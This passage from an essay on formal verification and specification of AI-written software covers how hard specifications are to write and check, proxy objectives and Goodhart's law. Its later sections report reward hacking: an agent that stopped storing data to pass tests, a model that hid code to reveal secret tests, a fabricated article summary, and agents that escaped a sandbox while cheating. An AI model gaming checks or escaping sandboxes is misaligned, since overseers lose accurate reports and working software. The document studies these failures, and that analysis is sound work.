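- The boot code leaves the kernel in the right starting state. The proof covers what happens from then on.

The proof that the seL4 kernel behaves correctly doesn't limit how long its operations take. A separate proof shows that programs can't pass information to each other through the kernel's stored data, but it leaves out timing. An attacker could still use the kind of timing leak that Paul Kocher found in cryptographic devices.

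More verification could narrow each of these assumptions. Someone could verify the boot code, but would then have to trust whatever loads it. For lean-zip, the next step would be to verify Lean's runtime, which would still leave the C++ compiler and the operating system to trust. Extending a proof replaces trust in one layer with trust in a model of the layer below, and the lowest layer is a physical machine that engineers can only test.

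Most programs are far from fully verified. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how precisely programmers should specify the code that AI writes, points out that a verified core still has to work with databases, caches and code that reads common file formats, much of it from unverified open-source libraries. For these parts, testing the assumptions directly may be the better use of effort. Fonseca and colleagues built tests that focus on the boundary between verified and unverified code, and these tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found.

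Pesce argues that a remaining trusted base is acceptable because it is far smaller than the systems it supports, and people can audit it once and reuse it everywhere. Reuse does justify more scrutiny than any single program would get, but it also spreads the damage when the audit misses something. For example, the memory bug that Claude found through lean-zip was present in every version of Lean 4 up to that point.

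## Can people write and check software specifications, and can AI help?

Most of the verified programs described so far do jobs that are unusually easy to specify. A compression library should give back the original data, and a compiler should produce machine code that does what the source code says. A shop owner who asks a programmer to "make the refund process fair" also wants something, but a prover can't check a program against that request. If most software is like the refund process, making proofs easier to produce won't help much unless people get better at writing specifications or AI systems can write them.

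### Why compilers are easier to specify than refunds

In *Specifications Don't Exist*, Mike Dodds of the formal-methods company Galois imagines aliens who will destroy humanity unless it delivers a formally verified version of the GCC compiler within a year. He thinks an enormous budget would be enough, because people already know how to verify a compiler. But if the aliens demanded a verified web browser, nobody could start, because nobody can say precisely what a browser is supposed to do.

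Dodds lists what the most useful specifications have in common. They use fairly simple mathematics, and people can reason with them. They describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and everything else. Designers and users agree that the system should match them, and they stay much the same when the system changes. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers (programs that read structured data) and microkernels such as seL4 have specifications like this. Verification has had its main successes with these kinds of software, which Dodds considers a tiny and unrepresentative niche.

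A compiler's specification can borrow most of its content. The definition of the C language fixes what the source code means, the processor's manual fixes what the machine code means, and the specification only has to require that the two agree. The main property of a compression library is shorter still:

decompress(compress(x)) = x, for every input x.

A library that compresses nothing would satisfy the property, but the property doesn't depend on customers, laws or business habits, so it will still be right in twenty years.

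You might start specifying the refund process by requiring that two customers whose cases have the same facts get the same decision. A program that refuses every refund satisfies this, so you add that the shop must refund any defective item returned within 30 days. Then a parcel arrives on day 29, or a customer sends back 40 of her last 50 orders, or someone misses the deadline because he was in hospital. You can write a rule for each case, but you are then deciding the policy, and the owner, the customers and a court might decide differently. Nothing outside the specification fixes the meaning of "fair" the way the definition of C fixes the meaning of a program.

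Organizations usually have plenty of informal specifications, but Dodds finds that these don't match one another. Clients have given him a two-slide presentation, or 7,000 pages of requirements. When he tells them the system departs from the document, they reply that it doesn't matter, or that they changed that six months ago. When he asks whether a new specification should allow some behavior, they often say they have never thought about that situation. In such cases, nobody has yet formed an intent that could be written down.

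His main example is the PDF format, which Galois spent several years formalizing with the association that maintains the standard. When a document won't open, users blame the PDF reader, so every reader tries to repair files that break the standard, each in a slightly different way. Dodds reports that most files in a large collection of PDFs were neither clearly good nor clearly bad. The specification that Galois produced describes neither what real PDF readers do nor what people think they should do.

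PDF readers are parsers, though, and parsers are among Dodds's exceptions. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes an AI system called 3DGen that translated the prose standards for 20 network formats into formal descriptions. A second tool then generated verified parsers from those descriptions. Whether a program has a usable specification seems to depend less on the kind of program than on whether its users have agreed on what counts as correct.

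*It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, is more hopeful. It estimates that 100 to 120 person-years of work would produce 8 to 10 "big specifications" for shared infrastructure. But its examples, such as cryptographic libraries, operating-system cores and processor instructions, are mostly components that Dodds would also expect to work. The piece also asserts, without giving data, that errors are at least as common in specifications as in implementations. Only 2 of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified distributed systems were in the specifications, though experts had written those specifications, for systems that are fairly easy to specify.

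Dodds's strongest claim is that no precise and coherent specification can be written for most systems. His evidence is the PDF format and his experience with clients, which is suggestive but not a survey. Verification also doesn't require a complete specification. The Rust compiler guarantees that a program written in the language's safe subset has no memory errors, whatever else the program does. A shop could prove that its software never refunds the same order twice and leave questions of fairness to people. Dodds himself ends by asking for partial specifications that, like tests, are useful immediately.

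### Reading and writing formulas

Even people who agree on what they want still have to express it in a formal language or check what someone else wrote. Experiments on this have mostly used temporal logic, a family of languages for describing what must happen over time. In the best-known version, LTL, G(x) means that x always holds, F(x) that x holds at least once, X(x) that x holds at the next step, and x U y that y eventually holds and x holds until then.

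Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the work in *Little Tricky Logic* after a roboticist made a mistake in a short introduction to LTL during a research talk. Neither the speaker nor the audience, which knew some LTL, noticed it. The researchers first used 90 students' answers to find likely misunderstandings, then gave three more groups short translation questions, mostly about a panel with red, green and blue lights.

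| Group | Wrong answers when writing a formula | Wrong answers when reading one |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students | 47% | 24% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out G. "Whenever the red light is on, the blue light is on" should be written G(red → blue). Without the G, the formula covers only the first moment, so a system that breaks the rule later still satisfies the formula.

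Some participants added an operator instead, and wrote G(red) U (not red). This requires the red light to stay on forever and then go off. Greenman and colleagues call the formula unsatisfiable, which is nearly right. The easily missed exception is that, under the usual definition of U, the formula holds if the red light is off at the first moment, because there is then no earlier moment at which G(red) must hold.

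Some of the English was also ambiguous. Several students took "Blue will turn on" to mean that the light must change from off to on, while the researchers meant that it would be on now or later. Greenman and colleagues labeled these answers reasonable variants but listed them with the errors, so the error figures for writing may be slightly too high.

Translating one short formula is still easier than judging whether a specification achieves a goal. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 adults on such judgments, some from formal-methods research groups and most from the general public. The specifications used signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and measured quantities to LTL. Each participant saw 30 of 60 cases, each showing a starting position in a game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue robot's plans. To win, blue had to reach the flag and bring it home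 without running into a red robot. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it.

Participants answered 45% of the cases correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. That is better than the 33% expected from guessing randomly among three answers, but worse than the about 50% expected from answering "valid" every time, since half of the 60 specifications were valid.

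Participants' accuracy was low mostly because of specifications that allowed a loss, which they misjudged more often than not. They were usually right about valid specifications. As a made-up example, suppose a specification requires blue to be at the flag and at home, each at some time in the first 30 steps. The obvious plan, fetching the flag and returning, wins. But if blue starts at home, it has met the second condition before it moves, so it could also satisfy the specification by going to the flag and staying there, without bringing the flag home. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

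Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The 13 participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with a similar game, tested whether making people think harder would help. The 55 participants each judged ten specifications as valid or invalid, so guessing would give 50%. Two groups had to show their work by drawing three winning paths that met the specification before answering "valid", or one losing path that met it before answering "invalid". One of these groups also learned immediately whether each path met the specification. Both groups took roughly twice as long as the control group. They scored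 66% and 67%, compared with 62% for the control group, but the difference was not significant. With fewer than 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

The exercise may have failed because three winning paths are little evidence that all the others win. When participants wrongly accepted an invalid specification, the paths they had drawn usually did meet it. They had understood the rules but hadn't found a path that followed them and still lost. One participant described a better approach, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

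Neither study shows how well an engineer would do with a familiar system and several weeks. The participants were new to the game, and Siu and colleagues say they don't extend their numbers to real robots. A computer could also have searched for the losing plans, but only after someone had formally defined winning. The results still undermine the common assumption that a specification is easy to understand because it is short and precise. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that claimed this kind of advantage for temporal logic, and none had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors.

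### A specification that an empty list satisfies

Lahiri uses *intent formalization* to mean automatically translating what a user informally wants into specifications that a computer can check. A specification can be a single test, an assertion that the program checks while it runs, or a full contract that a verifier proves for every input. In each case, only the user can decide whether the specification is right.

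One of his examples resembles the sorting program that returns nothing. GPT-4 had to specify a method that finds the common elements of two lists, a and b. It wrote a *postcondition*, which is a condition that the program's output must meet, in the verification language Dafny. In Python it amounts to this:

```python
assert all(x in a and x in b for x in result)
assert len(result) == len(set(result))
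```

Everything in the result must be in both lists, and nothing may appear twice. Expert reviewers had labeled the specification "strong". This program satisfies it for every pair of lists:

```python
def common(a, b):
    return []
```

A tool can detect the weakness before anyone writes a program. It starts from a test, such as that [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] should give [2, 3]. Lahiri calls a specification *sound* on a set of tests if it accepts all the right answers, as GPT-4's does. The tool then alters the right answer in various ways. The specification's *completeness* is the fraction of these altered answers that it rejects.

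| Damaged answer | GPT-4's postcondition | After the correction below |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3, 4] | rejects | rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | rejects | rejects |
| [2] | accepts | rejects |
| [] | accepts | rejects |

On these four answers, the completeness of GPT-4's postcondition is 50%. A damaged answer might still be acceptable, since some requests have several right answers, so the tool puts one question to the user: would an empty list be a correct result for [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4]? The user says no. The postcondition needs another line, which requires every common element to appear in the result:

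```python
assert all(x in result for x in a if x in b)
```

The corrected version still accepts [3, 2]. No tool can determine whether that is an error, because the user never mentioned order. The corrected version also forbids repeats, which the user didn't mention either. For [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], the user might want [2] or [2, 2], and someone has to ask which.

### Five ways to check a specification

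TiCoder, a system that Lahiri and colleagues built, chooses such questions automatically. It generates several programs from the same request and looks for inputs on which they disagree. It shows the user one of these inputs with a proposed output and asks whether the output is right. The user can answer yes, no or undefined. Each answer eliminates the programs that conflict with it, and the approved examples remain as tests. If every answer halves the number of possible interpretations, three questions are enough to narrow eight to one.

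In a study with 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. The effect is large, though the study was small and used benchmark problems. Examples didn't clearly help participants in Hurley and colleagues' study, probably because the participants chose their own and tended to choose ones that worked. TiCoder chooses cases where interpretations differ. It can't detect a misunderstanding that all its programs share, and generating enough programs takes a lot of computation when they are long.

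Examples can also help the person who writes the formula. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which displays behaviors that satisfy a formula. If the writer notices a behavior that the formula shouldn't allow, they can revise it. The researchers found the tool useful for their own formulas about dangerous traffic situations, even though they have backgrounds in logic.

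An example covers only one input, so in a second approach, a model turns a description, often with some tests, into a postcondition that covers every input. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight bugs in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. These included some that Daikon, an older tool that infers rules from a program's past runs, had missed. The study dates from 2024, and today's models would probably do better. But a model still has to guess the rule from examples, and the tests can't expose a wrong guess about an input they don't include.

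*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) therefore recommends that domain experts help prepare the tests before anyone writes the specification, including cases the specification must accept and cases it must reject. A computer can rerun the tests whenever the specification changes, without calling the experts back. The paper investigates whether language models could write these tests too, but holds that validation can't be fully automatic, because it requires the judgment of the people the system is for.

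A third way to check a specification is to test whether it rejects wrong answers. The Lean benchmark Verina has a median of 5 right and 12 wrong cases per task. In one task, removing the element at position 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] should give [1, 2, 4, 5], since Lean counts positions from 0. The wrong answers are [1, 2, 4], which has the wrong length; [2, 2, 4, 5], which changes an element before the removed one; and [1, 2, 4, 4], which changes an element after it. A specification that omits the requirement on length, on earlier elements or on later elements will accept the corresponding wrong answer.

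You can also damage the program instead of its output, as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronFleet's protection against repeated requests. Either way, someone has to think of the right kind of damage, and a team that has never thought about repeated requests is unlikely to test a program that mishandles them. Lahiri points out that the damage should resemble the mistakes people and AI systems really make.

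Counterexample search relies less on people's imagination. A tool takes two descriptions that should agree, such as a specification and a program or two versions of a specification, and looks for a case where they differ. It can try far more cases than a person could, and a proof that the two agree rules out any difference. But a counterexample doesn't show which description is wrong, and the search won't detect a requirement that both leave out.

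Finally, a model can translate the formula back into plain language for the user to read. GPT-4's postcondition would become "everything in the result is in both lists, and nothing appears twice". The translation is accurate, but it sounds so much like a description of common elements that most people would probably approve it. The missing requirement is no easier to see in English than in Dafny, which fits Siu and colleagues' finding that English made no significant difference. Back-translation should work better on a formula with an odd meaning. If someone left the G out of the rule about the lights, the English version would mention only the first moment, and a reader might wonder why. The translating model should see only the formula, because it may repeat the original request if it sees that too.

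### How often AI-written specifications are right

Scores have risen quickly. When *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 wrote a sound and complete specification for 52.3% of the tasks in one attempt. It scored higher, 72.6%, on writing the programs. In November 2026, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reported new results on the same tasks in *AUXSPEC*, including one for a fairly small model they had trained to write specifications.

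| Model, one attempt per task | Description only | Description and test cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8% | 86.2% |
| AuXSpec-27B | 84.5% | 91.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score doubled when it also received test cases. Some of the gain may come from seeing the expected format, but the tests probably also settled details that the prose left open.

Verina scores a specification by comparing its results on test cases with those of a reference specification written by people. According to Wang and colleagues, CLEVER, a 2025 benchmark of 161 Lean problems, uses a stricter method. It requires a proof that the new specification is equivalent to the expert's, so a specification can't pass just because the tests missed an error. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) objects that such proofs bring back the dependence on specifications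 written by people, which take a lot of work and may themselves be biased or inconsistent. Failure to find a proof also doesn't show that the specification is wrong.

The human references are fallible. Harmonic's prover refuted 23 tasks in Verina, and in each one either the specification or the reference program was wrong, even though at least two of Verina's authors had inspected every task.

AuXSpec tries to avoid needing an expert's specification for every problem. It starts with a fixed set of tests, computed from existing solutions to problems on the practice site LeetCode. A language model then writes a *precondition*, which defines the valid inputs, and a *postcondition*, which describes a right answer without saying how to compute it. A computer often can't run such a description. For example, "no shorter route exists" gives no procedure for checking an answer. So AuXSpec adds a second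 postcondition that Lean can execute, and runs the tests on that. Other language models judge whether the specification is faithful to the problem. Afterwards, AI agents try to prove that the two postconditions agree on every valid input.

Wang and colleagues produced specifications for 3,037 problems in this way, which allows a rough estimate of what each kind of check misses. Trying to prove that the two postconditions agreed exposed errors in 31 problems, all of which had passed both the tests and the judges. One of the researchers then compared 300 of the problems with their descriptions and found errors in 21. In nine cases both postconditions contained the same misunderstanding, so the proof that they agreed was valid but did not reveal the error. A later attempt to prove the programs correct exposed one more error, which the researcher had missed.

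The models they trained make a similar number of mistakes. Two of the researchers read 100 specifications that had passed the automatic checks and confirmed 90. All the errors were in the definition of valid inputs. If that definition is too narrow, it leaves out some inputs, and a proof about the program doesn't cover them. Similarly, nobody had checked Ariane 5's software against the new rocket's speeds.

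Ninety percent is impressive for one function, but large programs need many specifications. If a program needed 20 and each had an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The real figure could be higher, because errors tend to occur together and people would review the important parts. It could also be lower, because a LeetCode problem comes with a careful description, tests and known solutions, and most requests at work have none of these.

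### When one model writes everything

Lahiri's simplest example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. Suppose the user wants the second and a model assumes the first. The model writes a program, a postcondition and some tests, all based on its assumption, and then proves that the program meets the postcondition. The tests pass and the kernel accepts the proof, but the user gets the wrong list.

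A second model could review the specification, but it might make the same assumption, and then someone would have to check the reviewer. Adding more reviewers doesn't solve this problem, because each has only the same ambiguous request to go on. Checking the specification requires some evidence of what the user wants that doesn't come from a model's reading of that request.

Models can write worse specifications when they see the program. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models both a requirement and a program that was sometimes wrong. When the program was wrong, the models sometimes wrote specifications that were too weak, followed the program's error or failed to expose the mismatch. More elaborate prompting didn't fully fix this. The formal specifications were also worse at predicting whether a program met its requirement than HoarePrompt,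 which doesn't use formal specifications. AuXSpec avoids part of the problem by locking the specification before any model writes the program, so nobody can weaken it later to make the program pass.

A failure is also hard to learn from when one model writes the specification, the program and the proof. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* notes that any of the three could be the cause.

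The user's own answers are the most direct evidence, though each covers only the case in the question. Tests can also provide evidence if they come from a source other than the model. AuXSpec's tests come from solutions that existed before the model wrote anything, so they don't depend on how the model interpreted the problem, but they inherit any mistakes in those solutions. A company might use past refund decisions or reports of bugs that customers complained about, though new software usually has no such record.

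A person can also check the specification by reading it against the request. In AuXSpec, this check found 21 errors that the tests and the judges had missed. The experiments with temporal logic suggest that such readers will still miss many errors, especially if they look for cases that work instead of cases that fail. A second specification, written by someone who hasn't seen the first, helps when the two writers might understand the request differently.

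Damaged answers, counterexample searches, proofs of agreement and back-translations help by finding the few cases that are worth a person's time, but they don't contain independent evidence about intent. In the common-elements example, the tool found that the specification allowed an empty list, and only the user could say that this was wrong.

People can also save effort by reviewing properties that cover a lot of code. Lahiri describes ClassInvGen, which proposes *class invariants*, rules that must hold for a whole module however the program uses it. He says one well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for single functions. For the shop, such a rule might be that the refunds for an order never exceed what the customer paid. An owner can understand this rule and check that it matches what she wants, and it applies to every function that pays money out.

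She may not be able to answer the harder questions yet. If a tool asks whether a parcel that arrived on day 29 can be returned on day 31, she may reply, as Dodds's clients do, that she has never thought about it. TiCoder lets her answer "undefined", but the program will still have to do something, and if nobody decides what, the shop will end up following the model's guess.

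## Why does a small omission matter more when the solver is powerful?

Suppose the shop owner is tired of complaints about slow refunds and asks for the average wait for a decision to be as short as possible. A program that can only reorder the queue will shorten the wait a little. A program that can also decide the cases could cut it to almost nothing by refusing every request the moment it arrives. In both cases the owner forgot to say that she also wants the decisions to be right. The omission does no harm with the weaker program, because it can't refuse anyone. An employee could refuse everyone, but would know that the owner didn't want that.

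What people leave out of a request usually takes money, time or effort to provide, so a search for the fastest, cheapest or highest-scoring answer tends to drop it, even if nobody involved wishes to cheat. Smith's refrigerator supplier had to be perverse to send a chilled plastic bag, but a program could choose the same bag just by searching thoroughly for the cheapest object that meets the contract.

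### Two goods and 100 units

In a simple example, a system divides 100 units of a resource between two goods, giving x units to the first and y to the second, so x + y = 100. The true value to the person is ln x + ln y, so each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before, and the value falls without limit as either good runs out. The system's goal, however, is to maximize x alone. Here x is a *proxy objective*, a measurable goal that stands in for what people want.

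| x (the proxy) | y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 99.9999 | 0.0001 | −4.61 |

A system that starts at 20/80 and can move only 30 units does the person some good, even though nobody told it about y. If it can move 60, the person gains nothing, and any further increase in its power leaves them worse off than before it started. Raising x from 99 to 99.99 increases the proxy by 1% but lowers the true value by 4.6 units. Each further hundredfold cut in y lowers the true value by another 4.6 units, without limit, while x increases by less each time.

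Anyone who tested a weak version of the system would see the true value rise with the proxy, and might reasonably conclude that x was a good goal. Something similar happens with language models. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites 2022 work in which Leo Gao and colleagues optimized models harder and harder against a learned score. That score kept rising, while a second score, which stood in for human judgment, rose at first and then fell.

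### The theorem about omitted goods

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a human gives a robot a proxy goal. The human cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A constraint limits which states of the world are possible, and increasing any attribute uses up some of what the constraint allows. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of them. The robot changes the world gradually and eventually maximizes the proxy. They assume nothing else about how the robot searches.

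Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest level. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, which would loosen the constraint and let the robot raise an attribute that the proxy does count. The proxy would then go up, so the state couldn't have been final.

This need not be bad, since the lowest level might be perfectly tolerable. The main theorem states when it is bad:

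Suppose the set of possible states whose true value is at least u is closed and bounded for every u. Then optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings the true value down to any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. If the set is not closed and bounded for some u, at least one incomplete proxy can be optimized without the true value ever falling below some fixed level.

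"Bounded" means, roughly, that if you push the world far enough in any direction, you reach a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns and some technical conditions together guarantee this. Each further unit of resource must add less value the more there is of an attribute, until it adds almost nothing. The example with two goods meets the theorem's conditions if you take ln x and ln y as the attributes.

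One example of the model is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement. If the site starts with 1 for each rewarded attribute and 7 for each of the other two, its total is 16. The best possible state is 5 for each attribute, for a total of 20, and the robot may well pass close to it. But the site ends with about 7.1 for each rewarded attribute and 0 for the others. Its total is then about 14.1, which is lower than at the start, although the loss in this example is limited.

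### When a proxy is safe

The catastrophe in the two-good example depends on three conditions, and changing any one would prevent it. First, the goods compete for the same 100 units. If each had its own supply, raising x would not reduce y. Second, the true value has no lower limit. If it were √x + √y instead of the sum of the logarithms, the best value would be 14.1 and the worst the system could do would be 10, which is a real loss but not a catastrophe. Third, the system can push x all the way to 100. If it had to stop at x = 50, maximizing x alone would have given the best result.

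*SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that almost every proxy is "hackable", meaning that it can rise while the true value falls. A hackable proxy can still be a good goal for a weak system, as x is for any system that can't push it past 50.

One NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) bluntly wrote that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if it can reach an arbitrarily bad region. The conference's meta-review mentions a concern about how far the results apply to real settings. The concern is fair, because the theorem describes the limit of complete optimization, which no real system reaches. Whether a particular omission is dangerous depends on facts about the world that the theorem doesn't specify, such as how low the omitted good can go and how quickly.

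Theorem proving is one of the safe cases when the formal statement is right, because any valid proof will do, however strong the prover is. But if the statement can be read as an easier problem than the one intended, a stronger prover is more likely to find that reading, as happened with Erdős problem 124.

The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops tracking what people want once somebody optimizes it. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four kinds. In the regressional kind, picking the highest score also selects for luck. In the extremal kind, a relation that holds in the ordinary range can break at the extremes, as it does between x and the true value. In the causal kind, raising the measure may do nothing for the goal because something else caused both. In the adversarial kind, other agents may manipulate the measure for their own purposes.

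### A database that stored nothing

The best-known recent case comes from Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*. They asked a coding agent to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version handled six times as many requests and passed every correctness test. It had stopped storing the values. The benchmark's values followed a predictable pattern, so the program could work out what each answer should be when a test asked for it. If the value for each key had been the key written twice, for example, this would have been enough:

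```python
def put(key, value):
    pass                 # store nothing

def get(key):
    return key + key     # compute what the benchmark expects
```

The story has changed a little in retelling. Lorica (2026) reports it accurately in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, from a talk by Ion Stoica, one of the Berkeley researchers. A week later Lorica wrote that the agent had abandoned "the requirement to store data", but in the original account nobody had written that requirement. Krentsel and colleagues remark that few people would think to state that a store must store things, and add, "certainly we didn't!"

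They describe two gaps: the requirements didn't say that the store must keep whatever values its users supply, and the model of the environment contained only predictable values. Random test values would have defeated the agent's trick, but the requirement would still have been missing. The store could still have lost everything in a crash, for instance, if nobody had required it to survive one.

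A formal specification would have helped in this case if someone had thought to include the requirement "for every key and every value, a get after a put returns that value." The requirement fits on one line, and the agent's program can't satisfy it.

Krentsel and colleagues also separate reward hacking, their name for what the agent did, from ordinary bugs. A programmer may overlook a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, and the tests may miss it by chance. But if an agent removes the locks that prevent the race because the program runs faster without them, the search has selected the flaw for its effect on the score. More searching therefore makes reward hacking more likely, but not ordinary bugs.

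*SpecBench* suggests that the database was not an isolated case. It gives agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests, then runs hidden tests that check how the features work together. The difference between the two scores measures how far the agent has fitted its program to the visible tests. Republic World's *AI-Generated Code Has a Testing Problem. Here's How to Address It* describes the most extreme result, a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorized outputs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

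### How much does GPT-5.6 Sol cheat?

When agents exploit gaps often enough, their abilities become hard to measure. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June it published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that differ only in how they treat attempts that involved cheating (METR, 2026).

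| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR counts exploiting bugs in the evaluation and using strategies that the task disallowed as cheating. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested with the same basic setup. For several of the most informative long tasks, every usable attempt involved cheating, so discarding those attempts left no data.

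METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of the model's ability, and it thinks the wording of the prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. OpenAI had the right to approve the report before publication, though METR writes that it changed no conclusions as a result. The spread among the three numbers is more informative about the effect of a gap in a specification than any single figure. The same attempts imply a horizon of about a day and a half of work if you reject answers that merely satisfied the scorer, and of nearly seven weeks if you accept them.

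### A controlled comparison

Striking examples of specification gaming don't show what causes it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing something its developers and users didn't intend. In one, the file describing one of the model's tasks is empty, and the scoring code checks only that every answer is present and correctly formatted. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring code and made up a summary of an article that didn't exist. In another setting, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

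They then compared four pairs of open models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model when its answers score well. In every pair, the trained model exploited the settings more often, with relative increases between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

That fits the idea that stronger solvers do more damage with the same gap, but the training both makes a model more capable and rewards it for getting past checks, which may teach it to look for ways around them. Some of the untrained models also couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything. Letting the same model reason for longer is a cleaner test of the effect of searching harder. All the models tested this way exploited the settings more overall at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped in three of the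 six comparisons, and every model had at least one setting where the effect went the other way. This is weak evidence that more reasoning by itself leads to more exploitation.

Laboratory settings may also exaggerate the problem. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two earlier studies of reward hacking and found a "consistent weak positive signal". In one of them, models trained on a series of increasingly serious exploits then tampered with their own reward in under 1% of attempts in new settings. According to the review, neither study establishes how readily such behavior would appear in realistic use. The case of the database agent partly addresses this doubt, because nobody had designed its task to tempt it. So does an incident from July 2026, mentioned by Krentsel and colleagues, in which agents working on a cybersecurity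 benchmark broke out of their sandbox and compromised other people's production systems while trying to cheat the evaluation. These cases show that such behavior happens outside experiments, but not how often.

### Limiting the search, adding constraints, revising the goal

One response is to have the system optimize less. In the two-good example, a system that stops at 50 does as well as one that knows the true value. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* lists proposals for limiting optimization, including one that Jessica Taylor made in 2016. Her system considers actions that a trusted person might take and chooses at random from the tenth of them that score best on the proxy. It is then at most ten times as likely as the person to take a disastrous action. But it loses most of the benefit of searching widely, and in practice nobody knows at what point a system should stop optimizing.

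Another remedy is to add constraints. If y may not fall below 10, the true value can't fall below 6.80. The system will still push y down to 10, so the limit must be a level the person finds acceptable. A third good that nobody mentioned also remains unprotected. When agents sped up the compression library lean-zip, the proof was a constraint of this kind, but it didn't protect memory use. Lorica adds that a limit should be something the agent can't get around. Taking away its credentials for a sensitive system is safer than telling it to keep out.

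Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider the most general constraint, which is to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. They admit that protecting a large and unknown set of things is hard. The constraint can also rule out all progress. If x is 20, y is 80 and every unit is in use, x cannot rise unless y falls.

Their other remedy is to revise the goal often. Suppose the person checks the result each time the system moves 20 units. At 40/60 she still wants more x, so she lets it continue. At 60/40 she stops it, and the true value is 7.78, slightly below the best. If the system reaches 99.99 before her first check, the checks are useless. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that revision guarantees improvement if the system wastes nothing, the proxy always covers what the person currently cares about most, and the world doesn't change faster than she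 can react. Without the assumption about waste, the system might destroy much of an omitted good for a tiny gain, and in the worst case the best policy is to switch it off immediately.

Economists have long experience with this approach. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) describes how parties who can't foresee everything sometimes sign a deliberately incomplete contract and plan to renegotiate it once they know more. Krentsel and colleagues want software teams to use evidence from deployment in the same way, because people often discover a requirement only when something violates it. In their example, someone doesn't realize that refunds need human approval until an agent has paid out its first four-figure refund. Revising the requirements afterward is acceptable in that case because a shop can absorb the loss, but it is a poor remedy for a mistake that nobody can undo. Another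 proposal is to build systems that remain uncertain about their goal and so have a reason to ask.

### A right goal that the system doesn't pursue

All these remedies assume that the system pursues the goal it was given and that the goal is incomplete. But METR's definition of cheating also includes strategies that the task had disallowed. In those cases, the instructions already contained the condition, and the model ignored it. Similarly, when Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues explicitly told models not to exploit particular features of a setting, the models exploited them much less, but some still did.

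The two-good example shows how this can happen even with a perfect specification. Suppose training rewards the system for the full true value, ln x + ln y, but only puts it in situations where x is between 20 and 50. In that range, more x always means more true value. A system that has learned to maximize x therefore makes the same choices in training as one that has learned to maximize the true value, and the two get the same scores. Once the system that maximizes x can move beyond that range, it raises x to 99.99, just as it would if the specification had left out y.

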